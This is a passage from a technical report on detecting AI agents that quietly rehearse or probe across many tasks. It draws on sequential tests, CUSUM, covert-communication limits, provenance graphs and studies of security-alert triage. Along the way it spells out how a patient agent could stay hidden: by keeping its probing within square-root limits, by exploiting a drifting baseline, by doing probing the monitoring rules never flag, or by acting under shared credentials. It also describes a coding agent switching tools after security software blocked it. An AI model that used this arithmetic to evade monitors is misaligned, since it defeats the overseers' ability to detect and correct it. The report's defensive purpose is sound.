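With five runs of each kind, one failure changes the result by 20 percentage points, so small effects would take many more runs to measure. The company would also need a copy of its systems that it could restore to its state just before the call. That is feasible for investigating a few suspicious traces but expensive for 10,000 tasks a day.

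A judge model takes less computation than replay. Wen and colleagues trained a small one on their replay results, and in successful traces it agreed with replay on 95% of steps in a simulated household and 88% in a simulated shop. Those figures mostly reflect steps that change something, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge would assess probing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge can't establish what caused an agent's behaviour just by reading a transcript, unless researchers have checked the method against actual replays. A company could use a judge to pick out doubtful calls, then replay only those.

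Fixed rules are another option. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) credits a call only if it ran successfully, didn't repeat an earlier one, and matched an item in a graph of the evidence the task requires. This works much better for retrieving invoices, where the evidence is easy to list, than for finding out why sales fell.

### Why ordinary work also fails the test

Agents make many calls that turn out to be unnecessary. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that in 71% of successful runs the agent recovered from at least one error. The task didn't need the mistaken command, so that command fails the necessity test even though the mistake was innocent.

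Exploration also produces steps that turn out to be unnecessary. An agent without a file's location may open three folders to find it, though only the last was needed. Extra steps can also be a sign of good work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents on the same tasks and found that those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. A company that penalized every unnecessary call might therefore make its agents perform worse.

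Tool calls can also be informative without being necessary. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images. Of the cases where a judge model considered the tool's output informative, an agent without tools had already solved 60% for one system and 79% for the other. Many of the calls only confirmed an answer.

Simple rules do little to separate wandering from useful exploration. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes software that monitors agents for clumsy behaviour, such as repeated identical calls. Its developers chose not to detect wandering exploration while a task is running, because recognising it depends too much on the task.

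A better version of the test would judge each call by what the agent knew at the time. The reviewer would ask whether any plausible result could have changed what the agent did next for this task. Recounting the invoices before sending them would pass, because the count might have revealed that one was missing. A mistyped query would also pass, since the agent expected it to return something useful. Opening the payroll table to answer a request for invoices would still fail.

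The permissions page remains a borderline case. The agent may have been checking whether it could export the file before trying, which would be a sensible precaution. That explanation becomes less convincing if the agent opens the page in dozens of tasks and never changes its plans afterwards, but a detector that reads one trace at a time can't detect the repetition.

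## Detecting slow attacks across many tasks

A company has to combine evidence from many tasks to notice that an agent keeps opening its permissions page for no reason. Security teams have the same problem with low-and-slow attacks, in which an intruder spreads the work so thinly that no single event or short window looks abnormal. Defenders can add up many small deviations until chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which requires only counts. They can also link scattered events into a chain of cause and effect if they have a record of what each task touched.

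### Weighing the evidence after every event

A port scanner is a program that tries many network addresses to find machines worth attacking. Most of its connection attempts fail because it is mostly guessing, while ordinary visitors usually know which address they want. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) presents a detector based on this difference. Sequential hypothesis testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, weighs the evidence after every event and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

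The detector keeps a likelihood ratio for each outside machine and updates it whenever that machine tries a new local address:

new ratio = old ratio × P(outcome if a scanner) ÷ P(outcome if harmless)

Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. The likelihood ratio therefore starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 4 while each success divides it by 4. To catch 99% of scanners with a false positive rate of 1%, the detector declares a scanner when the ratio reaches 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and a harmless visitor when it falls to 1/99. If a visitor's first four attempts fail, the ratio reaches 256 and the detector declares a scanner.

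The researchers tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, it needed about four addresses to identify a scanner, while two established intrusion detectors needed more: 21 for Bro and 14 for Snort. It also caught 96% of the scanners, compared with 15% for Bro and 13% for Snort. Those detection rates overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers had labelled 692 of the 813 scanners themselves, based on roughly 80% or more of each machine's attempts having failed. The detector measures almost the same thing, and the researchers admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The difference in speed is better evidence, since it also holds for the 121 scanners that Bro had flagged independently.

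The sequential test's main advantage against slow attacks is that it counts attempts and ignores the time between them. Snort's default rule required five addresses within 60 seconds, so a slow scanner could avoid triggering it indefinitely. Under the sequential test, a scanner that waits an hour between attempts is detected after the same number of failures as a fast one. But Jung and colleagues had only 24 hours of data per site, so they could not test scans that lasted for weeks.

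The same test can run on an agent's tasks. Suppose a monitoring rule flags 1% of the invoice agent's ordinary tasks, and would flag 2% of all its tasks if the agent rehearsed in one of every hundred. Each flagged task doubles the ratio, and each unflagged task lowers it by about 1%. With the same two limits, the test needs about 1,150 tasks on average to identify the rehearsal, or just under six days of work at 200 tasks a day. It needs far more events than it does to detect a port scan because 98% of even a rehearsing agent's tasks are unflagged.

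Jung and colleagues note that a scanner could hide by adding connections to servers it already knows about, because each successful connection lowers the ratio. A rehearsing agent would be hidden in the same way without trying, since nearly all its work is ordinary. If it rehearsed in one task in 300, its flag rate would be about 1.3%, and the test described above would clear it about three times in four. The detector also stops monitoring a machine once it has classified it. That may be acceptable for a scanner, which starts scanning when it arrives, but an agent might do ordinary work for months before a model update changes its behavior.

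### CUSUM and the 10,000-task example

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, never reaches a final verdict of harmless. It keeps a running total of small excesses, returns to zero when there is nothing to add up, and carries on:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the day's z-score, the allowance k is the excess to ignore each day, and h is the alarm limit. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly.

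In the example of 10,000 tasks a day, the monitoring rule flags about 100 ordinary tasks. If tasks are independent, chance alone makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. Ten tasks with rehearsal add ten flags, a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an invented run of days might look like this:

| Day | Flags | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
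| 1 | 108 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 115 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 97 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 112 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 121 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 104 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 118 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 109 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 113 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

No day comes near 130 flags, where a daily limit of three standard deviations would trigger, but the total passes 5 on the ninth day. The textbook compares how long the two methods take on average, and its figures translate into flags as follows:

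| Extra flags a day | Days until an alarm, daily limit | Days until an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 5 | 155 | 38 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects the ten extra flags in about ten days instead of 44, with fewer false alarms. These figures are for a two-sided chart, which also detects decreases. According to the tables in SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a chart that detects only increases takes the same ten days but has a false alarm only every 931 days. The daily limit is faster only for large jumps, so many factories run both methods.

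An alarm also gives a rough starting date, because the excess probably began soon after S was last zero. It does not show which tasks are rehearsal. The nine days in the example contain 997 flagged tasks, and a reviewer would still have to find the 90 or so that are genuine rehearsal.

The method depends heavily on a correct baseline. If the true average is 102.5 flags and the company has recorded it as 100, the error has the same effect on the chart as a real shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and causes a false alarm about every 139 days. With an error of five flags, false alarms come about every 38 days. The number of flags may also vary more than chance predicts, for example because invoices are harder to find at the end of each quarter. If the real standard deviation is 20 and the company sets the chart to match, ten extra flags are only half a standard deviation and take 38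 days to detect.

### What pooling buys

Now suppose 100 agents, each with its own identity, share the 10,000 tasks equally, and the company monitors each identity separately. Each identity averages one flag a day, with a standard deviation of one. The ten extra flags add 0.1 to each identity's daily average, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. SAS Institute's tables do not list a shift that small, but the average detection time must lie between 139 days, for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and 465 days, for no shift. A standard approximation puts it at about 350 days.

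With 100 charts running, false alarms also multiply. If each chart has one every 465 days, the company gets one every four or five days, and real rehearsal would make alarms only slightly more frequent. The company could raise h until false alarms across the fleet fell to one every 465 days. The first alarm caused by rehearsal would then come after roughly five months, compared with ten days for the pooled count. Both estimates assume the counts follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for an average of one flag a day, but the gap between the estimates is too large for this to matter much.

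Pooling works because the extra flags add up faster than the noise. If n identities each have the same small shift, their combined count shifts by:

pooled shift = √n × individual shift

For 100 identities the factor is ten, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation becomes one full standard deviation. This is useful for detecting a habit that every copy of a model shares, which peer comparison would miss, but it requires a baseline from before the habit appeared.

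Pooling works badly when only one agent rehearses. If one agent goes from one flag a day to two, its own chart detects the change in about ten days, but across the fleet the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation. A company therefore needs charts at several levels, such as the agent, the type of task, the model version and the whole fleet. Adding charts takes little computing because each CUSUM stores only one number between days, but it produces more false alarms.

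### The square-root law

A patient agent could respond by rehearsing less often. The theory of covert communication, which studies how to send messages without anyone noticing them, addresses how much activity can stay hidden in the long run. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved what is now called the square-root law. When a sender hides a weak radio signal in noise, the amount of information that can get past a watcher grows only as the square root of the number of observations. A sender who tries to exceed that rate will eventually either be noticed or send a message too faint for the receiver to decode.

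The proof uses the fact that one observation of a weak signal of strength s provides evidence proportional to s², so n observations provide evidence proportional to n × s². To keep that total below a fixed limit, the sender must reduce s in proportion to 1/√n. The total signal sent, n × s, then grows only in proportion to √n.

A version for counts is closer to the problem of extra flags. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, considered a sender who slips extra packets into a stream of network traffic. The ordinary packets arrive at random at a known average rate, and the watcher sees only when packets arrive. The sender can stay hidden if:

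extra packets ≤ ε × √(2 × expected packets)

ε limits how much better than guessing the watcher can do. For a watcher who guesses, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1. By the formula, no watcher can get that sum below 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.1 and 100 expected flags a day, an agent could safely add about 1.4 flags in one day, 14 in 100 days and 27 in a year. The safe total grows only tenfold when the time grows a hundredfold, so the safe daily rate keeps falling. An agent that added ten flags a day would exceed the expected total after 100 days by 1,000 flags, or ten standard deviations. Under these assumptions, any steady rate of rehearsal eventually becomes detectable.

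The law rests on strict assumptions. The watcher knows the true average exactly but can't read the packets, and each event is independent of the others. Defenders can read an agent's calls, so a single query to the payroll table may expose the agent without any counting. But the law covers only activity that is counted. If the monitoring rule never flags a certain kind of probing, an agent can do any amount of it without changing the total. The radio version also assumes that sender and receiver share a secret, which has no obvious counterpart in rehearsal.

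### Why a wandering baseline removes the guarantee

The law fails when the watcher does not know the average strength of the noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that when the noise strength changes randomly, the watcher has no constant baseline for comparison, so a sender can transmit undetected at a steady rate indefinitely.

Suppose the average number of flags per day can settle anywhere between 90 and 110 for ordinary reasons, such as a new customer or a redesigned finance system. The company then sees an average of 110 for a year. Harmless work might account for all 110, or for 100 with rehearsal adding the other ten. Both would produce the same pattern of counts, so collecting more counts can't distinguish them.

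The uncertainty about the total has two parts that grow at different speeds:

uncertainty after T days ≈ 10√T from chance, and up to 10T from the baseline

After one day, chance and the baseline each account for 10 flags. After 100 days, chance accounts for 100 flags and the baseline for up to 1,000. An agent that stayed within the baseline's share could add 3,650 flags in a year, instead of 27 under the square-root law. An updating baseline makes this even easier.

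Two later results limit this conclusion. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) confirms that a steady hidden rate is possible when the watcher is uncertain about the noise, but finds that the rate falls to zero as the sender demands an ever smaller chance of detection. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes earlier work in which the watcher restored the limit by measuring the noise accurately when nobody was transmitting. It then shows that a steady hidden rate is possible again, against any detector, when a separate jammer disturbs the watcher's measurements.

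Companies rarely have a quiet period, because their agents work every day. They could run a second group of agents, built on a different model, on a random sample of the same tasks. If a redesigned finance system causes more flags, the number should rise in both groups, and the difference between them should stay roughly constant. Tracking that difference would remove much of the drift in the number of flags, provided the second model doesn't have the same habit and the redesign affects both models alike. Network defenders face a similar difficulty. Alsaleh and van Oorschot's *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* examines scan detection in networks where machines and services come and go, so even an honest visitor's connection attempts can fail.

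### Linking events with a provenance graph

Defenders can't distinguish ten unrelated mistakes from ten steps of one plan by counting flags, so they also look at how events are linked. A provenance graph records the links between events on a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and each edge shows that one started, read, wrote to or contacted another.

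Suppose a program downloads a file in March, and in June a second program opens it and then sends data to an unknown address. A detector that analyzes one day at a time would treat the March and June activity as separate, unremarkable events. In the graph, the file links them in a single path, regardless of the time between them, as long as the edges are retained.

Detectors use these graphs in several ways. HOLMES (2018) matches events to known techniques from each stage of an intrusion, such as gaining entry or reading sensitive files, and connects the matches into a small summary graph that grows as the attack proceeds. The HOLMES paper reports high precision and few false alarms in tests against nine real-world threats. UNICORN continually condenses a long-running graph into short numerical summaries that it can compare with normal ones, so it doesn't need a list of techniques. KAIROS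 trains a neural network on how a normal graph changes over time, then gives each new event an anomaly score. HOLMES would be the hardest to adapt to rehearsal, since nobody has a catalogue of rehearsal techniques for it to match.

Two successors from 2025, Orthrus and Velox, learn to predict what kind of edge should connect two nodes, and treat badly predicted edges as suspicious. Orthrus uses the surrounding graph and its history, while Velox uses a much simpler model that looks mainly at the nodes' names and paths. Newer work adds language models. The ANCHOR system in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) uses one to investigate suspicious parts of the graph and recover the traces of the attack.

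All these detectors have to deal with dependence explosion. A web browser that runs for a week reads thousands of files and writes thousands more, and the graph can't show which input influenced which output. Every file the browser writes then appears to depend on every file it read earlier, and a search from one suspicious event can cover most of the machine.

### How well the detectors did on DARPA's data

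Most published results come from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, in which testers attacked monitored computers while ordinary activity continued. DARPA released data from one exercise in 2018 and another in 2019. Several detectors had nearly perfect reported scores on these datasets, but recent re-examinations suggest that the scores poorly predicted what an analyst would see.

One reason is the way researchers counted correct alerts. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) re-examined the detector ThreaTrace on the CADETS dataset. An analyst would have had to open all 994 alarms that ThreaTrace raised, but only seven were on nodes that its own label list marked as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The published scoring method gave the same alarms a precision of 93.8%, because it counted an attack node as detected if an alarm lay within two steps of it in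 the graph and ignored false alarms within the same distance.

The results depend just as much on the labels. The same alarms from another detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 94.4% on CADETS under one published list of attack nodes and below 0.1% under another. *Where the Numbers Come From* doesn't settle which list is right. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that the most comprehensive list available left out several attacks that DARPA's reports describe, including a phishing email with a program attached.

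Moon and colleagues found that the released code for four detectors, Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC, also used the attack labels in the test data to choose a model version or an alarm threshold. When they retested Orthrus and Velox on two datasets without using the labels for these choices, the detectors' average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding every attack with few false alarms.

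The researchers also ranked nodes by suspicion and counted how far down the list an analyst would have to read before reaching at least one node from every labelled attack:

| Detector | CADETS | CLEARSCOPE | THEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 8,804 | 46 | 1,600 |
| Orthrus | 1,228 | 15 | 15,377 |
| Velox | 1,174 | 47 | 443 |

These figures are averages over five to 40 trained copies of each detector. An analyst could read the list for CLEARSCOPE in a morning, but the lists for the other two datasets would often be too long to read. No detector was best on all three datasets.

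*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared the learned detectors with an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path was not in the training data. When the researchers set thresholds without using the test data, the allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets. On THEIA it scored 0.27, compared with 0.25 for Theseus, the researchers' own detector, 0.10 for Velox and zero for Orthrus. All these F1 scores are low because most detectors found only a small part of each attack. For example, 88% of Velox's alerts on CADETS were correct, but its F1 was below 0.01.

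Graphs can still outperform the allowlist. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold on THEIA, its F1 rose to 0.62, well above the allowlist's. THEIA had the most complete records, with 87% of the descriptive fields filled in, compared with 24% for CADETS. A sophisticated detector seems to need detailed records to outperform a list of familiar names, although the datasets differ in other ways too. The allowlist also can't catch an intruder who uses only programs already on the machine, and it would miss an agent that rehearses with its normal tools for the same reason.

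### A provenance graph for a fleet of agents

Programs and files are the wrong level of detail for agents, because one program may run thousands of tasks. A graph that could reveal rehearsal would need at least six kinds of node:

| Node | What to record | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, who made it, start and end | Every call to its purpose |
| Agent instance | Model version, instructions, running time | Tasks done by the same copy |
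| Credential | Who holds it, what it permits, when it was used | A server's own log to an agent |
| Memory file | Each entry written, changed or loaded | One task to later tasks |
| Shared service | Each item left or collected, and by whom | One agent to other agents |
| Resource | The table, page or file opened | What an agent found to where it used it |

The edges are timed actions, such as "task 4,112 wrote entry 87" or "task 9,350 loaded entry 87". Suppose that in March the invoice agent opens its permissions page during an ordinary task and adds the names of three tables it can read to its notes. In May, another task loads that entry and queries one of the tables, even though the table has nothing to do with the task's invoices. Each step could have an innocent explanation, so an investigator looking for deliberate practice would need to find the path that joins them.

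Dependence explosion would be severe if the graph recorded only whole files. If an agent did 200 tasks a day and updated the same notes file in each, its latest task after 90 days would appear to depend on all 17,999 earlier ones. Recording individual entries greatly reduces the problem. If the software loads three entries for each task, the task has at most three direct predecessors through its notes. Even these links can overstate dependence, because the model may not use every entry it loads.

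Some links would remain invisible. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights and leaves no entry to follow, so the graph can connect the training run only to the model version as a whole. Text that an agent rewrites is also hard to follow. Software can match an exact copy of a table name in two tasks, but if the agent writes "the salary data is open to us", a person or a model has to recognise that this refers to the payroll table.

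Evidence for any of this has to come from agents, and the DARPA data include no agents. Moon and colleagues also excluded links between different computers, which matter most when agents pass findings through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Retention and cost

A company can't connect two events if it deleted its records of the first before the second happened. The attackers did a trial run in SolarWinds' software about fourteen months before SolarWinds learned of the attack, so logs kept for only 90 days would have been deleted by then. A company would need to keep records of its agents' work for at least the longest interval over which it wants to detect rehearsal, plus the time an investigation takes.

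Detailed records of a whole computer's activity are large. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) used 28.3 GB of the 2018 DARPA data from one computer, and 295.8 GB of the 2019 data from three. A graph of agents' tasks could be much smaller. If 10,000 tasks a day make 12 calls each, and the edges for one call take up 1 kilobyte, the graph would grow by 120 MB a day, or about 44 GB a year. Keeping the full result of every call, at an average of 20 kilobytes, would add almost 900 GB a year.

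The company could therefore keep the edges for several years and the full contents for a few months, but an investigator who finds an old path may then be unable to read what the agent saw. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the contents longer for calls that look unnecessary, though the company would have to recognise those calls at the time. Requests and results may also contain personal data, which a company may not be allowed to store for years.

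A short history also produces more false alarms. Orthrus and Velox set their alarm limit at the highest score found in a period of clean activity. If new activity is similar to the old, the chance that a harmless item exceeds that limit is:

1 ÷ (number of clean items + 1)

With 9,999 clean tasks, about one harmless task in 10,000 would trigger an alarm, compared with one in 100 with 99 clean tasks. Moon and colleagues demonstrated this effect on CADETS by discarding part of the clean data for one trained model. The typical number of false alarms rose from two to 464, although the model and the test data stayed the same.

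### What shared credentials hide

Jung and colleagues noted that a single network address may represent many machines, and one machine may use several addresses. Of the 33 harmless machines their detector flagged at the larger laboratory, 29 were web crawlers or proxies, and a proxy passes on traffic from many people. A login shared by many agents creates the same problem.

Suppose all 10,000 daily tasks use one database login and each takes ten minutes, so about 70 are running at any moment. If the database's log shows a query to the payroll table, any of those 70 tasks could have made it. If a second suspicious query follows a month later, there are 4,900 possible pairs of tasks, and the graph can't show which pair, if any, belongs to one chain. The agents' own logs might narrow this down, if no agent has altered them.

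Shared credentials affect totals less than they affect links. The company can still count payroll queries under the shared login and run a CUSUM on the count, which works like a pooled chart, but it can't divide the total by agent or type of task to find where the excess comes from. If one agent uses several credentials, the company has to know which ones belong together before it can add up their counts.

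The most useful fix is to issue a short-lived credential for each task, so every server automatically records which task made a request. Where a server can't support this, a gateway can attach a task identifier to each request. Either approach reduces the 70 candidates to one, unless an agent obtains another task's credential. That would create an unusual edge from one task to a credential issued for another.

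With reliable links, a company would also know which agents' counts to combine. Suppose five of the 100 agents load the same notes file and together produce two extra flags a day. These five normally average five flags a day in total, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so two extra flags are a shift of 0.9 standard deviations, which CUSUM would detect in 10 to 17 days. Across the whole fleet, the same two flags are a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations and would take more than 139 days to detect. A company should choose these groups before looking at the counts, because if it tries enough combinations of agents, some will show an excess by chance.

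## False alarms and what they cost

In the fleet of 100 agents, a CUSUM chart of the pooled count gives a false alarm only about once every 465 days, but a real alarm does not identify the tasks behind it. To find those tasks, people have to read alerts about individual tasks. When rehearsal is rare, most of those alerts will be false.

### How rarity sets the workload

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the share of alerts that are correct:

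precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of rehearsal tasks that the rule flags) and f is the false positive rate. The product b × d is the share of all tasks that contain rehearsal and trigger an alert, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are ordinary but trigger an alert.

In the example of 10,000 tasks a day, b is 0.1%, d is 100% and f is 1%. The rule flags all ten rehearsal tasks and about 100 of the 9,990 ordinary ones, so 9% of its 110 alerts are real. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per alert, a day's alerts take 27.5 hours to read, which is more than three people's full working day. Other assumptions change the workload a great deal:

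| Rehearsal tasks a day | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Analyst hours a day | Hours per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 110 | 9% | 27.5 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 1% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 11 | 9% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Half the alerts are real when false and correct alerts are equally common, which requires:

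f = b × d ÷ (1 − b)

For ten rehearsal tasks a day, that is a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and for one a day it is 0.01%. The detection rate affects precision much less. Catching only half of the ten tasks would lower precision from 9% to 5%, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it from 9% to 50%.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the rule checks whole tasks or individual calls. If it checks each of a task's 12 calls separately and wrongly flags 1% of calls, about 11% of ordinary tasks will contain at least one flagged call, and precision will fall below 1%. To keep false alarms to 1% of ordinary tasks, the rule could wrongly flag only about one call in 1,200.

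Detectors with excellent test scores can still produce mostly false alerts. TraceAegis, the rule-learning detector with an F1 of 0.97 on clinic traces, flagged about 3% of the normal ones. On 10,000 tasks a day, that would be 300 false alerts, or 75 hours of reading, and only 3% of alerts would be real even if it caught all ten rehearsal tasks. Nearly one in five traces in its test set was abnormal, so the false alerts had little effect on its F1.

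### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to overlook the base rate when they interpret a positive result. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The numbers are almost the same for one rehearsal task a day and a false positive rate of 1%.

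Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. With a rate of one in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and precision would be about 2%.

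The number of intrusions was a guess, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so was the number of false alarms a person would tolerate. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, draws on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. By that standard, analysts might start to ignore even the system in the third row of the table above.

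Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. Some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, although those results came from a single study of fairly simple statistical methods.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. One reason they gave was that errors do more harm in attack detection than in, say, book recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each missed attack may be serious. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common. A detector that reports only that something is unusual leaves the analyst to work out what it means, a problem they called the semantic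 gap. An alert about an agent's visit to its permissions page has the same problem, because the analyst still has to find out whether the task gave the agent a reason to look.

### What analysts mean by "false"

Most large companies have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that reads alerts and decides which to investigate. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff online and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five in the UK. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their monitoring tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one centre. The researchers recruited through senior managers, so the sample was not random.

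Most of the alarms that interviewees called false came from activity that matched the rule but had a legitimate reason. One analyst called these "benign triggers." For example, a rule for detecting outdated versions of Java kept going off because many companies knowingly run them. Other alarms were wrong. A rule meant to catch database attacks went off whenever one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command.

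In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction among 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre, recorded from April 2018 to July 2022. The SOC's team of nine received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so these shares may not hold for an ordinary company.

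The 100 daily false alerts in the worked example are benign triggers too, since in each case an agent did open something its task did not need. A more accurate rule for spotting unneeded access would not remove them. Analysts need to know why the agent opened it. They can still use a harmless alert, for instance to remove the invoice agent's permission to read the payroll table.

Analysts may find it harder to explain an alarm than to judge whether it is true or false. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre (SOC) six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. These percentages are rough because the sample was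 small. If an analyst closes a rehearsal alert for the wrong reason, that reason may become a rule for closing similar alerts, which could do lasting damage.

Teams also dismiss alarms that are correct and serious. In 2013, new detection software at the US retailer Target spotted the malware that thieves were using to steal card data. Target's security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. OpenAI's on-call staff likewise let a run continue after the port-sweep alert of 27 June 2026.

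### Coding agents that set off attack alarms

By 2026, ordinary coding agents were setting off rules that security companies had written to catch intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined seven days of June data from Windows computers running the company's security software. Of the cases in which a rule blocked something an agent had started, 56.2% involved access to stored passwords or other credentials, and 28.8% involved running suspicious code. Sophos counted each affected machine once per category, so an agent's repeated attempts did not inflate the figures.

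In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download an installer for the programming language Python from its official website, using a built-in Windows program. The security software blocked the attempt because intruders often misuse that program for downloads. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another built-in program, which the software also blocked. Sophos points out that this kind of switching used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script.

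Sophos calls its analysis a short first pass. It doesn't publish the number of machines or the share of agents that triggered a rule, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate. Sophos also thinks some of the rules should stay as they are, because decrypting a browser's saved credentials is risky no matter who or what does it.

Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, published larger numbers. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer sorted these by what had actually happened:

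| Category | Share of AI-related alerts | What Intezer counted |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed |
| Risk | 5.8% | No break-in, but a real exposure, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off |
| Attack | 0.02% | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation |

"Noise" here mostly means harmless activity that matched a rule, as it did for the SOC analysts. About 15 alerts fell into the attack category. None was a compromise caused by a customer's own agent, and some were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait. Therefore, not all of the 73,000 alerts are about agents' behaviour.

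The growth figure is also hard to interpret. Fishbein reports a rise of 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, but applies it in one place to the share of alerts and in another to their number. The same article later gives a figure of 18-fold growth in six months. Intezer was also adding customers then, which would raise the number of alerts even if agents behaved no differently. The upward trend is probably real, since another vendor reports something similar. According to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, an article on that company's annual threat report, AI now triggers 2.5 times as many of the signals CrowdStrike has to assess as people do.

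All three companies sell products that detect or sort such alerts, and none was looking for rehearsal. But their figures show that rules written for human intruders fire on agents doing legitimate work.

### Why agents make the problem worse

An employee whose login fails usually calls the help desk, but an agent tries another route because its developer trained it to finish the job. It may search ten folders for one invoice, or write a small script to get around a broken tool. These habits make agents useful, but they also lead to refused requests, use of unfamiliar resources and sudden changes of method, which security rules flag as signs of probing.

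Agents also run more queries than people. If a rule wrongly flags one query in 1,000, an accountant who runs 50 queries a day will trigger it about once a month, and an agent that runs 2,400 a day will trigger it more than twice a day.

When a coding agent uses an employee's login, analysts also have to work out who acted. Fishbein writes that before such agents were common, suspicious activity the user didn't know about usually meant an intruder had taken over the machine. Now an agent may have caused it. Fishbein recommends running agents in isolated environments, which limits their access and separates their activity from the user's.

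Finally, a model update can suddenly increase the number of false alerts. If the update makes agents retry more often and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the company in the example gets 100 more false alerts a day. One investigation might explain all of them. But an analyst who dismisses the whole batch as a side effect of the update could also dismiss alerts about probing behavior that the update introduced.

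### Adding up alerts before anyone reads them

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several weak signals about the same account or machine before asking a person to look. Security teams call this risk-based alerting, and the risk totals in behavioural analytics products work similarly. Suppose ten of 10,000 tasks are rehearsal, and two rules each catch half of those ten and flag 1% of the ordinary tasks. If the rules make their mistakes independently, both will flag an average of 2.5 rehearsal tasks and about one ordinary task, a precision of 71%.

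Agents' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because one broad search can open unfamiliar tables and also produce an unusual number of queries. If one in five of the ordinary tasks that trigger the first rule also triggers the other, the company will get 20 false alerts a day and precision will fall to 11%. In both cases the company misses three-quarters of the rehearsal.

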